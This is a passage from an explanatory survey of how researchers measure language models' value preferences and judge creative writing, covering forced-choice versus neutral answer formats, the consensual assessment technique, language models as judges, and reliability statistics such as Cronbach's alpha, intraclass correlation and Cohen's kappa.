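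Khan and colleagues' experiment does not refute all of *Utility Engineering*. It tested one model, and it averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to choices. It also compared one life with one life, where someone who values lives equally has no reason to prefer either. The prompts in *Utility Engineering* could vary the number of lives. A model that valued lives equally would save 20 people over 10 wherever they lived. If a model saved the 10 instead, the lack of a neutral option would be a poor explanation.

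### Stated and revealed preferences

Researchers also compare what a model says it values with what it chooses. A stated preference is an answer to a general question, such as whether privacy matters more than truthfulness. Researchers infer a revealed preference from choices in particular situations. In studies of language models, the situation is often a written dilemma with two possible actions, so the "revealed" preference is still inferred from answers to questions.

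In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how much the match between a model's stated and revealed preferences depends on whether neutral answers are allowed. They tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. For stated preferences, they asked about every pair of values in both orders and with five wordings, or 1,200 questions per model. For revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must pick one of two actions. Choosing an action counted as a win for the values behind it and a loss for the values behind the other. Either test could be a forced choice or include two neutral options, "equal" and "it depends".

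When models were asked to state their preferences and had neutral options available, they chose those options between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. A forced choice would have recorded a preference in all of those cases.

The researchers ranked the 16 values in each test and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. With no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

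where *n* is the number of values and *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks. A result of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. With forced choice in both tests, Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of about 0.2. When its stated preferences could be neutral, this rose to about 0.7. For 16 values, the change means that the typical gap between a value's two ranks fell from about six places to between three and four.

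The rankings excluded neutral answers, which helps explain the improvement. That leaves the comparisons on which the model has a clear leaning, and these leanings are more likely to show up again in the dilemmas. As with dropping test questions on which graders disagree, the remaining data are more reliable but cover less. The correlation of 0.7 measures how well the model's firm preferences match its forced choices, and leaves out the cases where it answered that neither value should win.

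Allowing neutral answers in both tests had the opposite effect, lowering the correlation to around zero or below for many models. A model that answered "it depends" to every question in both tests would be consistent, but there would be no wins and losses from which to calculate a correlation. The low correlations therefore don't show that these models say one thing and do another.

The answer format also changed a finding about capability. Across 16 models with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, capability was not significantly linked to how well a model's two rankings matched when both tests forced a choice (ρ = −0.2). When neutral answers were allowed only for stated preferences, the rankings of more capable models appeared to match better (ρ = 0.58). That link was weaker and not statistically significant when the researchers used an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation.

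### A ranking from leftover answers

A ranking of values becomes fragile when a model rarely chooses between them, as this invented example shows. The stated-preference test compares each value with 15 others, in two orders and five wordings, so each value appears in 150 questions. Suppose one model gives these answers.

| Value (invented figures) | Neutral | Won | Lost | Win rate without neutral answers |
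|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 147 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Privacy | 50 | 60 | 40 | 60% |

Truthfulness ranks above privacy because it won two of its three comparisons, or 67%, while privacy won 60 of 100. If one of those two wins had been a loss, truthfulness's win rate would have been 33%. If the model chose by tossing a coin, a value would win at least two out of three comparisons about half the time, but at least 60 out of 100 only about 3% of the time. The table therefore contains some evidence that the model favours privacy over the values it was compared with, and almost none that it favours truthfulness.

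Counting each neutral answer as half a win and half a loss reverses the order. Privacy then scores (60 + 25) / 150, or 57%, and truthfulness scores (2 + 73.5) / 150, or 50%. Mahajan and colleagues object that keeping neutral answers produces so many ties that no full ranking is left to compare. This is a good reason to exclude neutral answers when calculating a rank correlation. But if a model treats most of the values as equal, a strict order from 1 to 16 misdescribes the model.

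Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time. A model at that limit could remain with 12 decisive answers out of 1,200 in the stated-preference test. Each answer compares two values, so each value would appear in an average of 1.5 decisive answers.

### When the model can write its own reply

A neutral option lets a model decline to choose but not propose something else. Liu and colleagues (2025) built ConflictScope, a system that generates situations in which two values conflict, and compared models' multiple-choice answers with their replies in open conversation. Mahajan and colleagues report that when the models no longer had to pick between two options, they shifted from "protective" values, such as avoiding harm, towards "personal" ones, such as respecting a user's autonomy.

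One possible reason is that a written reply can serve both values at once. Suppose an inexperienced hiker wants to cross a mountain alone in winter. Given the options "refuse to help" and "respect the hiker's decision", a model might choose to refuse. In conversation, the same model might suggest an easier route, list the equipment needed and say when to turn back. A grader could reasonably count that reply as support for autonomy, although it also reduces the danger. The apparent change in priorities would then come partly from a third option that the multiple-choice version didn't offer.

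Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured what such lists leave out in *D2VBench*, a benchmark of 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese, each with four possible actions. In one, a pesticide dealer faces a ban on his most toxic products, but his father and his customers oppose any change. The model under test replies freely without seeing the options. Two other language models then match the reply to every option consistent with it. Some replies matched none of the four, and the researchers read 100 of these. In 62, the model had turned to an outside authority, for example by calling the police or going to court. The other 38 offered moral statements without a clear course of action. These shares apply only to the unmatched replies, but they show that a list written to cover the possible actions can omit a common one.

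D2VBench can match a reply to several options instead of forcing it into one, but its scoring can penalise replies that match more than one. Annotators mark one option in each dilemma as closest to universal values, and it gets a weight of 1.5. The score for each matched option is the percentage of its listed considerations that the reply covers, and the final score is a weighted average. Suppose a reply covers 8 of 13 points for the favoured option, or 61.5%. If it also matches another option and covers 5 of that option's 13 points, the final score drops to 52.3%. A compromise can therefore score lower than a one-sided reply, even though the benchmark was meant to allow for compromises. The scores also depend on how many considerations a reply mentions, so they only partly measure values.

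Models' questionnaire answers can differ greatly from what they write in free text. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) cites an earlier study, STONIC, that compared models' answers to a standard values questionnaire with their written responses to situations. The median rank correlation was about 0.04, so the questionnaire gave almost no information about the written responses. *GYROval* also summarises a dispute over the direction of forced choice's effect. One group of researchers found that survey answers became close to random after correcting for the order and labels of the options. Another found that cultural leanings grew stronger when models could answer freely.

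### The case for making models choose

If a researcher asks whether honesty and kindness are important, almost any model will say that both are. To learn which one the model puts first, the researcher needs a case where the two conflict. Mahajan and colleagues accept this, so they kept the conflicts between values and only added ways to decline.

A neutral answer may also reflect training rather than balance. Developers train chatbots to avoid taking sides, and the stock phrase about having no personal opinions, common in the Political Compass study, looks like a result of that training. If so, the neutral option lets the model avoid the question, and Khan and colleagues' five-point scale could have hidden a real leaning. If GPT-4o were indifferent and free of other biases, its four-point ratings should have averaged about 0.5 for every country, but they did not. Either the model weakly favours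 some nationalities, or some habit tied to country names determines its ratings when it has no preference, and the experiment cannot show which.

*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026) used forced choice to test eight models' film preferences. Each model made 20,000 choices between films from a list of 200. Every model favoured critically acclaimed films with little commercial success over box-office hits that critics had ignored, choosing the acclaimed films in 65.6% to 87.8% of these comparisons. Rankings from separate runs correlated at 0.83 or higher. The models also seldom made circular choices, such as preferring film X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. These cycles made up at most 12.7% of the possible cases, compared with 25% for random choices.

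Yet the ranking depended on what the question asked for. Changing "prefer" to "like more" or "closer to your taste" made little difference, with average correlations of at least 0.84. Asking which film the model would recommend to a general audience produced a very different ranking, which had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the others. The study therefore found a stable pattern in answers about preference, but that pattern is a poor guide to what the model would suggest for a family film night.

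Researchers can also test what a neutral answer means by improving one of the options. Suppose a model gives a neutral answer when asked to choose between saving one person in Chile and one in Ghana. If the second option becomes two people in Ghana, an indifferent model should choose it, because the extra life breaks the tie. If the model still gives a neutral answer when the choice is between one person and 100, it is probably avoiding the question or following a rule against comparing lives. This test works less well when the answer is "it depends", since a small improvement to one side may leave the missing facts just as important.

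Some evidence suggests that the format matters less than the Political Compass study implies. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) tested models on about 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics. It compared their answers across paraphrases, related questions, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were fairly consistent on all of these. People were also tested on paraphrases and related questions, and the models were at least as consistent as they were.

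The findings may differ partly because the studies tested different models. Röttger and colleagues ran their free-text comparison on GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral, while Moore and colleagues found consistency in larger models. Consistency also depends on the topic. On Moore and colleagues' measure of inconsistency, which has a maximum of about 0.46 for two possible answers, Llama 3 scored close to 0 on questions about women's rights and about 0.4 on questions about euthanasia. Consistency was lowest on some of the contested topics that best distinguish models with different values.

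### What better survey methods can repair

Some problems with forced choice come from taking too few answers. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave four small models 143 questions from the World Values Survey, which records people's attitudes in dozens of countries. He took either the most probable output or many random samples, with and without requiring the model to give its reasons first, and compared the answers with human averages.

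These choices of method changed the conclusion. When Mistral gave reasons and Libovický drew many samples, the typical distance between Mistral's answers and the average American answer was about 15% of the scale, similar to the distance between two Western countries. When he took only the most probable output, the distance was about 43%, greater than that between the United States and Iran. Like a single forced choice, the most probable output doesn't show how close the other answers were to being chosen.

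Even the better match was misleading, because it did not capture how people's answers to different questions are related. For example, people who want religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. On Libovický's measure of these patterns, human populations differed from one another by 0.64 to 0.95, while Mistral differed from the American pattern by 1.62 in the setting where its average answers were closest. It could match the average answer to each question without its answers as a whole resembling those of any group of people. Libovický recommends asking for reasons, drawing dozens of samples and using several measures, including one for these patterns. His models had at most nine billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones.

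Forced choice can also support comparisons between models, provided they all face the same questions. Didenko and colleagues wrote 224 short scenarios, each with two legitimate courses of action, and gave them to 20 models. One action in each scenario leaned towards secular or emancipative values and the other towards religious values or obedience. The share of secular and emancipative choices was 57% when the model had to act for someone and 80% when it judged someone else's behaviour. The ranking of the models was much steadier than the shares, and it agreed across roles, topics, languages and temperatures more than chance would predict.

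The rankings were stable mostly at the top and bottom. Models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places between roles, and one went from 19th to 4th. The options also appeared in a fixed order, with the secular or emancipative one second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the researchers could identify it automatically. A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore look more secular and emancipative than it is, and this habit would keep its rank stable. Swapping the order would remove this bias but double the cost, and Didenko and colleagues plan to do so for some of the models.

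A researcher who adds a neutral option but tests the model in only one role could still draw the wrong conclusion. Khan and colleagues also had five models compare cover letters rewritten to suggest different cultural values, such as individualism or collectivism. Changing whether the scale had four, five or six points shifted the average ratings significantly on five of six cultural dimensions, but only by 0.03 to 0.09. Changing whether the model was told it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach shifted them by up to 0.37.

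### Which claims each format supports

| Format | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, asked once | With this wording, the model picked A | The model strongly prefers A |
| Forced choice, repeated in both orders | The model picks A more often than B, or more often than another model does | An even split means indifference |
| Choice with a neutral option | How often the model declines to choose, and which way it leans otherwise | A full ranking of values that it rarely chooses between |
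| Free text | What a user is likely to receive in this situation | A strict order of values, since one reply can serve several |

The best test format depends on how people will use the model. If a company's software has to forward one of two job applications, a forced choice resembles the real decision, and even a slight preference could affect thousands of applicants. A person who asks for advice will receive several sentences, so a researcher studying that advice should read the full answers.

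Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims about a model's values to the setting of the test. For the experiment on lives, that would mean reporting that GPT-4o's ratings differ by nationality when it must favour one of two people, and that it expresses no preference when that option is available. The claim that GPT-4o values some nationalities above others is broader than either result supports.

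## Expert consensus as a standard: the consensual assessment technique

Psychologists who study creativity had to grade work without an answer key long before chatbots existed. Their best-known solution is the consensual assessment technique, in which experts in a field independently rate work from that field without set criteria.

Teresa Amabile, a social psychologist, introduced the technique in 1982. She defined work as creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is (quoted in Cseh and Jeffries, 2019, *A Scattered CAT*). Appropriate observers are people familiar with the work's field. She also had a more conventional definition, by which a creative product is a novel and appropriate response to an open-ended task. But a researcher cannot tell from the words "novel" and "appropriate" what score to give a particular poem. Amabile used the conventional definition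 to build theory and the one based on agreement to measure creativity (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011, *Consensual Assessment*).

### What each rule protects against

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two models writes the more creative metaphors about time, and collects 20 from each. The technique sets rules for gathering the metaphors and having people rate them.

All the metaphors should answer the same request. If the researcher asked one model for a metaphor and the other for a funny metaphor, a difference in the ratings might come from the request. *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity* (Amabile and Pillemer, 2012) explains that Amabile also wanted a task that did not depend much on special skills. She was studying how circumstances, such as expecting to be judged by an expert, affect people's creativity, and a few trained artists in one group could have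 hidden the effect. She used paper collages because almost anyone can make one. A researcher comparing models can drop this condition, because the aim is to find differences in skill.

The judges should know the field, and know it about equally well. People who don't know it may agree with one another, but about something other than the quality they were asked to judge. For example, Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, imagine asking middle-school pupils to rate films. The pupils might agree, but their ratings would show what appeals to pupils. Amabile at first sometimes spoke of "experts", but Hennessey and colleagues now require only enough familiarity with the field to have formed implicit standards. Far more people meet that requirement for collages than for physics papers.

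The researcher gives the judges no training and no criteria, and does not let them confer. In one study the judges read, "What creativity means to you can remain a mystery." If the researcher told the judges to reward surprising comparisons, their agreement would show only that they had followed instructions.

In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), 72 people with science or engineering degrees rated the originality of solutions to practical problems, such as how to increase the use of renewable energy. About half of them first saw three solutions that already had scores. These examples did not make their ratings significantly more accurate. The ratings correlated with those of an earlier expert panel at 0.47, compared with 0.44 for judges who saw no examples. But even this light guidance led judges to give less weight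 to an idea's distance from everyday ideas.

Judges rate the metaphors against one another and use the whole scale. If they compared each metaphor with the best they had ever read, most would get the lowest mark and the researcher could not distinguish between those. Each judge sees the metaphors in a different random order. If all the judges saw the same order, they might tire at the same point and give the later metaphors lower marks, which would look like agreement.

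When researchers use the technique on a new kind of task, the judges should also rate technical quality and, where it makes sense, aesthetic appeal. Researchers can then check that the creativity ratings don't just measure neatness. *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity* (Baer and McKool, 2014) reports that creativity ratings of Amabile's collages correlated at 0.81 with novel use of materials, 0.43 with aesthetic appeal, only 0.13 with technical goodness, and −0.26 with neatness.

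If the judges agree well enough, the researcher averages their ratings. The usual minimum is 0.70 on a reliability coefficient that reaches 1 when judges are perfectly consistent. The coefficient measures the reliability of the panel's average rating, so it tends to rise as the panel grows.

### How far judges agree

In one of Amabile's first studies, psychologists, art teachers and artists rated collages by 22 girls. Agreement was 0.73 among the psychologists and 0.88 among the art teachers, both above the threshold. But the artists' ratings correlated with the psychologists' at only 0.44, according to *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009). The members of a panel can therefore agree with each other and still disagree with another panel that could reasonably judge the same work. Across 21 of Amabile's studies of collages, poems and stories,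 agreement within panels ranged from 0.72 to 0.93.

Most early studies compared work produced under identical instructions. Chatbot users rarely send identical requests, so it matters whether the technique works on varied material. *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products* (Baer, Kaufman and Gentile, 2004) tested this on 308 pieces that American eighth-graders had written for many different school assignments. Thirteen writers, teachers and psychologists rated the 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems on a six-point scale.

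| Type of writing | Reliability of all 13 judges | Average correlation between two judges |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Personal narratives | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Poems | 0.87 | 0.66 |

The last column comes from three randomly chosen pairs of judges for each type. It is the better guide for a researcher who has only two judges.

Baer and colleagues think that agreement was unusually high because the pupils' abilities varied widely. Most people would agree that a vivid, finished story is more creative than three flat sentences. Two leading language models probably differ much less in ability than the schoolchildren in a national sample, so a panel that compares the models' stories may agree less, even if its members are just as skilled.

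### Who counts as an expert

Experts are scarce and expensive, so many researchers have used students instead. Kaufman and colleagues tested this substitution on 203 stories that college students had written in ten minutes, under the title "2305" or "execution". Ten published writers and 106 other college students rated the stories. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.71, so they shared about half their variation (0.71² ≈ 0.50).

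It took all 106 students to get that result. Kaufman and colleagues calculated that a panel of ten students would have a reliability of only 0.53, compared with 0.92 for the ten writers. A 2008 comparison found a correlation of just 0.22 between experts' and students' ratings of poems. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that students judge fiction better than poetry because they read more of it.

Experts do not always agree. Kaufman and Baer describe a study of children's musical compositions in which three composers disagreed so much that the researcher could not use their ratings. Music teachers agreed with one another and with music theorists. Second-graders and seventh-graders also agreed with each other, but their ratings did not correlate with those of the teachers or theorists.

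Cseh and Jeffries object that researchers have interpreted "appropriate observers" in too many ways. Some studies used designers with at least eight years of professional experience, while others used people with three years of coursework. Panels have ranged from two to 134 judges, and scales from three to ten points, often with little or no explanation. In one data set, each judge appears to have made 3,564 ratings, which may be so many that judges stop comparing the items with one another.

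Some of this variety may be justified, because the right panel depends on the task, as Kaufman and Baer argued in 2012. A jury for the Pulitzer Prize in poetry might be a poor choice for poems by nine-year-olds. But that flexibility also lets a researcher pick the panel that will give the desired result. Someone who tests AI-written stories could reduce that risk by naming the panel in advance and also reporting ratings from a different kind of panel.

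### Circularity, shared taste and the sample

A deeper objection is that the technique is circular. If agreement among judges is what makes a collage creative, a panel that agrees cannot be wrong, so its agreement is no evidence that it has measured creativity. Jeffries (2012) writes in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* that the judges may not know why a product is creative, but their agreement is enough. Kaufman and Baer call agreement evidence of validity, but also write that experts "define, through their collective wisdom, what is creative" in their field.

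Part of the reply is that the ratings must also pass other tests, which they could fail even if the judges agreed. One test uses the separate ratings of neatness and technical quality. Another is whether the scores predict real creative achievements. Laverghetta and colleagues cite earlier work in which they did so in several fields, which would be unlikely if the judges had agreed only about handwriting.

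The rest of the reply requires accepting that creativity is relative. Hennessey and colleagues hold that all judgements of creativity are specific to a time and place. On this view, if critics ignored a painter in 1880 and admired her in 1920, there is no further fact about which critics were right. Baer and McKool accept that expert opinion changes, but they pity artists "whose genius is only recognized when it is too late". Experts can recognise genius late only if it was there earlier, so this remark implies that the earlier experts were mistaken and that their consensus was fallible evidence.

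Judges may also agree because they learned the same taste. Amabile and Pillemer cite work by Hennessey and Kim in which raters judged stories and artwork by children in China, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and the United States, with high reliability. This is good evidence that the procedure works in different cultures, but it doesn't rule out local taste. Each country's judges could agree among themselves on different favourites, much as the psychologists and the artists did. Ruling that out would require showing that Korean and Saudi judges, for example, prefer the same stories.

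Finally, a score is meaningful only relative to the pool of work the judges saw. If one model's stories average 4.0 in one study and another's average 3.4 in a later study, the first model is not necessarily better. Kaufman and colleagues mention a partial remedy from educational testing, which is to put some of the same items in both pools. Suppose ten shared stories average 3.5 in the first study and 2.5 in the second. The first model's average is 0.5 above that of the shared stories and the second model's is 0.9 above, so the second probably did better. This calculation assumes that a one-point difference means the same to both panels.

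### AI stories in front of human judges

*Art or Artifice?*, published in 2023 by Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to apply expert judgement to AI fiction. The researchers summarised the plots of 12 stories from *The New Yorker* in one sentence each. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 then each wrote a story from every summary, similar in length to the original. Ten writers, teachers and literary agents judged the 48 stories without being told who had written them, with three judges for each story. They answered 14 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ending felt earned. Supplying questions breaks the consensual assessment technique's rule against set criteria, although another group of experts had helped to devise these questions.

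The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, compared with 30.0% for Claude 1.3's stories, 27.9% for GPT-4's and 8.7% for GPT-3.5's. The experts agreed only moderately on individual tests (0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but more closely on how many tests a story passed (a correlation of 0.69).

These pass rates are now only of historical interest, because all three models are long out of date. The human stories had also been selected by a famous magazine, while the models' stories had not been through an editor. The test was not fully blind either. The authors' names were hidden, but the judges still attributed more than 80% of the GPT stories to AI. A judge who recognises a machine's style may mark the story down for that reason alone.

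With newer models and more ordinary human writing, the gap disappears. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 human stories from the existing WritingPrompts collection with 100 stories by five models. Human raters gave the AI stories an average of 3.27 for creativity and the human stories 3.16, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI stories did significantly better on authenticity and elaboration. The change since 2023 does not measure how much the models have improved, because the human stories, the raters and the questions also changed.

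### Language models in the judges' seats

An expert's evaluation of one story cost Chakrabarty and colleagues about $20, so there is a strong incentive to use models as judges instead. But the three models they tried showed almost no agreement with the experts, averaging between −0.01 and 0.04.

In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025) got much better results with poems. They used 90 poems that other researchers had collected in 2015 and judged each poem's quality by where it had appeared. Thirty came from *Poetry*, a leading magazine, 30 from magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem, and 30 from an amateur forum where they had received no positive feedback. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o rated and ranked the poems in sets of 15, with five from each source. The researchers repeated this with 100 random sets and averaged the results.

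Claude's quality ranking correlated with place of publication at 0.87, and GPT-4o's at 0.82. In the 2015 study, lay judges' quality ratings had a correlation of −0.33, so they tended to prefer the amateur poems. The models did better when they compared fewer poems at a time, and Claude's correlation for quality was 0.57 when it had all 90 in one prompt.

If the top poem in a set of 15 gets 15 points and the last gets 1, perfect sorting would give the three classes averages of 13, 8 and 3. Claude's averages for quality were 11.65, 9.06 and 3.33. It put nearly all the amateur poems near the bottom but often mixed up the two kinds of magazine poem. Separating published work from forum posts is useful, but a prize jury needs to make finer distinctions.

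The study does not show that models can replace an expert panel. Lay judges are a weak comparison, because students' ratings of poems matched experts' ratings poorly. The standard was also a single decision by each magazine's editors, whereas the technique uses independent ratings of every poem. The prompts included instructions to list each poem by a file name made up of its author and title, so the judging was apparently not anonymous, and a model could have recognised a well-known poet's name.

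Sawicki and colleagues also report reliability between 0.90 and 0.99, which would be outstanding for a human panel. They measured it by running the same model ten times on one set of 15 poems. Because the ten runs share the same training, they are more like one judge rating the poems ten times than like ten separate judges. The high reliability shows that the model is consistent, but it would be just as high if the model were consistently biased.

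Amabile's rule about separate ratings exposes another problem. The models rated how innovative each poem was and, in a separate prompt, how similar it was to other poems. A poem that scores high on one should score low on the other. Yet in the published averages, the poems from *Poetry* came first on both and the forum poems last on both. Unless the researchers reversed one of the scales, the models seem to have rated general quality both times.

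Laverghetta and colleagues found a similar blending when two smaller models rated the engineering solutions. With rated examples in the prompt, the models' scores matched the expert panel's more closely, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.76. But the models' ratings of originality and its supposed components, such as cleverness and rarity, also became more correlated with each other, at up to 0.99. Among the human judges, no such correlation exceeded 0.67. A model can therefore predict a panel's overall score well without helping a researcher tell whether an idea is clever or merely rare.

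When language models rate literary text, the results vary with the model and the instructions. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings closely matched those of two human annotators, while GPT-4o tended to favour text written by models. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reports that under some prompts a model gave nearly the same score to every sample. In Tutone and colleagues' study, the model judge gave all 100 AI stories the top mark for creativity, and its creativity scores for the human stories correlated with human ratings at only 0.23.

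### Does consensus define good moral judgement?

Much of the procedure would work for moral advice. A researcher could collect 40 replies to the friend who ate the bad dinner and ask ten people to rate the judgement each shows. They would rate tone and style separately, because a fluent reply can seem wiser than it is. Choosing the raters is harder. Philosophers, counsellors and people who have kept the same friends for 50 years all have relevant experience, but panels drawn from each group might disagree, as the artists and psychologists did.

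For advice, it matters which of Kaufman and Baer's two claims about experts one accepts. Many doctors once thought it right to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. The more natural view is that they were mistaken. If expert agreement defined good judgement, though, hiding the diagnosis would have been good advice until doctors changed their minds, and a patient who objected earlier would have been wrong. Letting expert agreement define which metaphors are fresh does little harm, but people can be harmed by advice that experts agree on.

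Even if morality is nothing more than what informed people would agree on, the agreement that counts would presumably come after they had heard one another's reasons and listened to those affected. The technique rules this out by having judges work alone. Their ratings are better evidence as a result, because judges cannot copy the most confident person in the room, but the average of those ratings is not an agreement reached through discussion.

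Expert consensus on advice is best treated as evidence, and its strength depends on what the experts know. Counsellors may have seen how friendships fare after blunt remarks, so their agreement about a reply's likely effects deserves weight. Their agreement that honesty matters more than kindness deserves less, because their experience does not settle that question. Researchers can ask the panel about each reply's effects and overall merit separately, to see whether the experts agree on one, both or neither.

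The choice of judges can also determine which response is rated highest. Sawicki and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which lay Americans rated GPT-4o's moral explanations above those of an accomplished ethicist. This is evidence that the explanations persuaded ordinary readers, but it doesn't settle whether they were better. A panel of ethicists might have ranked them differently.

When judges rate advice by comparing replies with each other, they should also say whether each reply is acceptable at all. If all 40 replies told the friend to humiliate the cook, the least cruel would still get the top mark.

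The panel may also split over whether the friend should mention the salt. Researchers usually treat ratings with low agreement as unusable, as happened with the three composers. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) warns that taking a majority vote instead can erase meaningful disagreement between raters. If a researcher drops every dilemma that divides the panel, the test will again favour questions on which people agree. Publishing the full distribution of ratings, with the judges' reasons, lets researchers keep such dilemmas in the test without implying that they have one best answer.

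## What agreement between judges shows and what it does not

Whether a panel reaches the usual reliability threshold of 0.70 depends on how many judges there are, how much the rated work varies and which coefficient the researcher picks. A panel can also reach it when the judges agree about something other than the quality the researcher wants to measure.

### One pair of judges, several coefficients

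Suppose Ana and Ben rate four metaphors about time on a scale from 1 to 6. Ana gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ben always scores two points higher, so he gives 3, 4, 5 and 6.

Cronbach's alpha, a common choice in creativity research, compares the variance of the judges' combined scores with the variances of their separate scores:

α = (*k* / (*k* − 1)) × (1 − Σ*v* / *V*).

Here *k* is the number of judges, Σ*v* is the sum of the variances of each judge's ratings, and *V* is the variance of the totals. If the judges' ratings are unrelated, *V* equals Σ*v* and alpha is 0. Ana's and Ben's ratings each have a variance of 1.67, and their totals (4, 6, 8 and 10) have a variance of 6.67. Alpha is therefore 2 × (1 − 3.33 / 6.67) = 1, the highest possible value, although Ana and Ben never give the same score.

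The intraclass correlation is a family of coefficients, and some of them do count Ben's two points as disagreement. The model described in *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* splits each rating into an overall mean, an effect of the thing rated, an effect of the judge and a residual. Call the variances of the last three *A* (answers), *J* (judges) and *E* (error). For a single judge's ratings, the two main versions are

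consistency = *A* / (*A* + *E*)

absolute agreement = *A* / (*A* + *J* + *E*).

In the example, *A* is 1.67, *J* is 2 and *E* is 0, so consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 0.45. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* points out that alpha equals the consistency version for the average of the whole panel. Consistency is enough for picking the best metaphors, but a fixed pass mark requires absolute agreement.

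Cohen's kappa is for categories, such as pass and fail:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

Cohen's kappa has the same form as Scott's π, which Chandak and colleagues used, except that the chance agreement *P*ₑ is calculated from each judge's own pass rate instead of the average rate. If the pass mark is 4, Ana passes one of the four metaphors and Ben passes three. They agree on two, so *P*ₒ is 0.5. *P*ₑ is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375, which makes kappa 0.20.

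| Coefficient | Question it answers | Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha | How consistent are the panel's combined scores, ignoring constant differences between judges? | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | How consistent is one judge's rating, ignoring the same differences? | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | How far would another judge give the same score? | 0.45 |
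| Cohen's kappa | How often do two judges choose the same category, beyond chance? | 0.20 |

### Why a large panel can hide weak judges

The Spearman–Brown formula answers a different question, which is how reliability would change with more or fewer judges. If one judge's ratings have reliability *r*, the average of *k* similar judges has reliability

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Turned round, the formula gives the reliability of one judge from that of a panel:

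*r* = *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*).

Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, asked 106 college students and 10 published poets to rate 205 very short science-fiction poems. Alpha, which rises with the number of judges, was 0.935 for the students and 0.832 for the poets. The students' alpha was higher only because there were so many of them, so it doesn't show that they were the better panel.

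| | Students | Poets |
|---|---|---|
| Judges in the panel | 106 | 10 |
| Alpha for the whole panel | 0.935 | 0.832 |
| Reliability of one judge | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Reliability of ten judges | 0.58 | 0.83 |

The average rating of about 37 students would be as reliable as that of ten poets. Each student's rating is mostly noise, but the noise differs from student to student, so averaging cancels most of it.

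The 2008 paper reports 0.575 for ten students, almost exactly what the formula gives for the unrounded alpha. Rounding alpha to 0.94 first raises the result to 0.60. Cseh and Jeffries give the figure as 0.53, but that result belongs to the later study of short stories. Kaufman and Baer list the two results separately in their 2012 review.

The students' and poets' average ratings had a correlation of only 0.22, which is too low for noise alone to explain. If both panels had measured exactly the same quality, unreliability would have reduced the correlation from 1 to about √(0.935 × 0.832) = 0.88. The students therefore shared a standard, but it was mostly different from the poets', so adding more students would not have made their panel a substitute for the poets. Kaufman and colleagues add that even experts who agree may be using inappropriate standards or have misunderstood the instructions.

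### Reliability also depends on what the judges rate

Both intraclass correlations have the variance in answer quality, *A*, in the numerator, so panels agree more about answers that vary more in quality. If a judge's error variance is 1 and *A* is 4, consistency is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80. If the same judge rates a set of answers for which *A* is 0.5, consistency falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.33.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that alpha can be a poor guide to how often a judge is wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against checklists of ten points, and Zhu knew which points each answer contained. For the 180 answers with usable verdicts, Zhu calculated a version of alpha for yes-or-no scores, with the checklist points in the place of judges. It was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the true verdicts, which contain no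 errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied.

A good judge can therefore fall below a cut-off such as 0.70. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a low value of a related coefficient as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that this coefficient also depends on the spread of the samples. Where the true verdicts are known, error rates are more useful because, unlike alpha, they show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present, so nearly all its mistakes were lenient.

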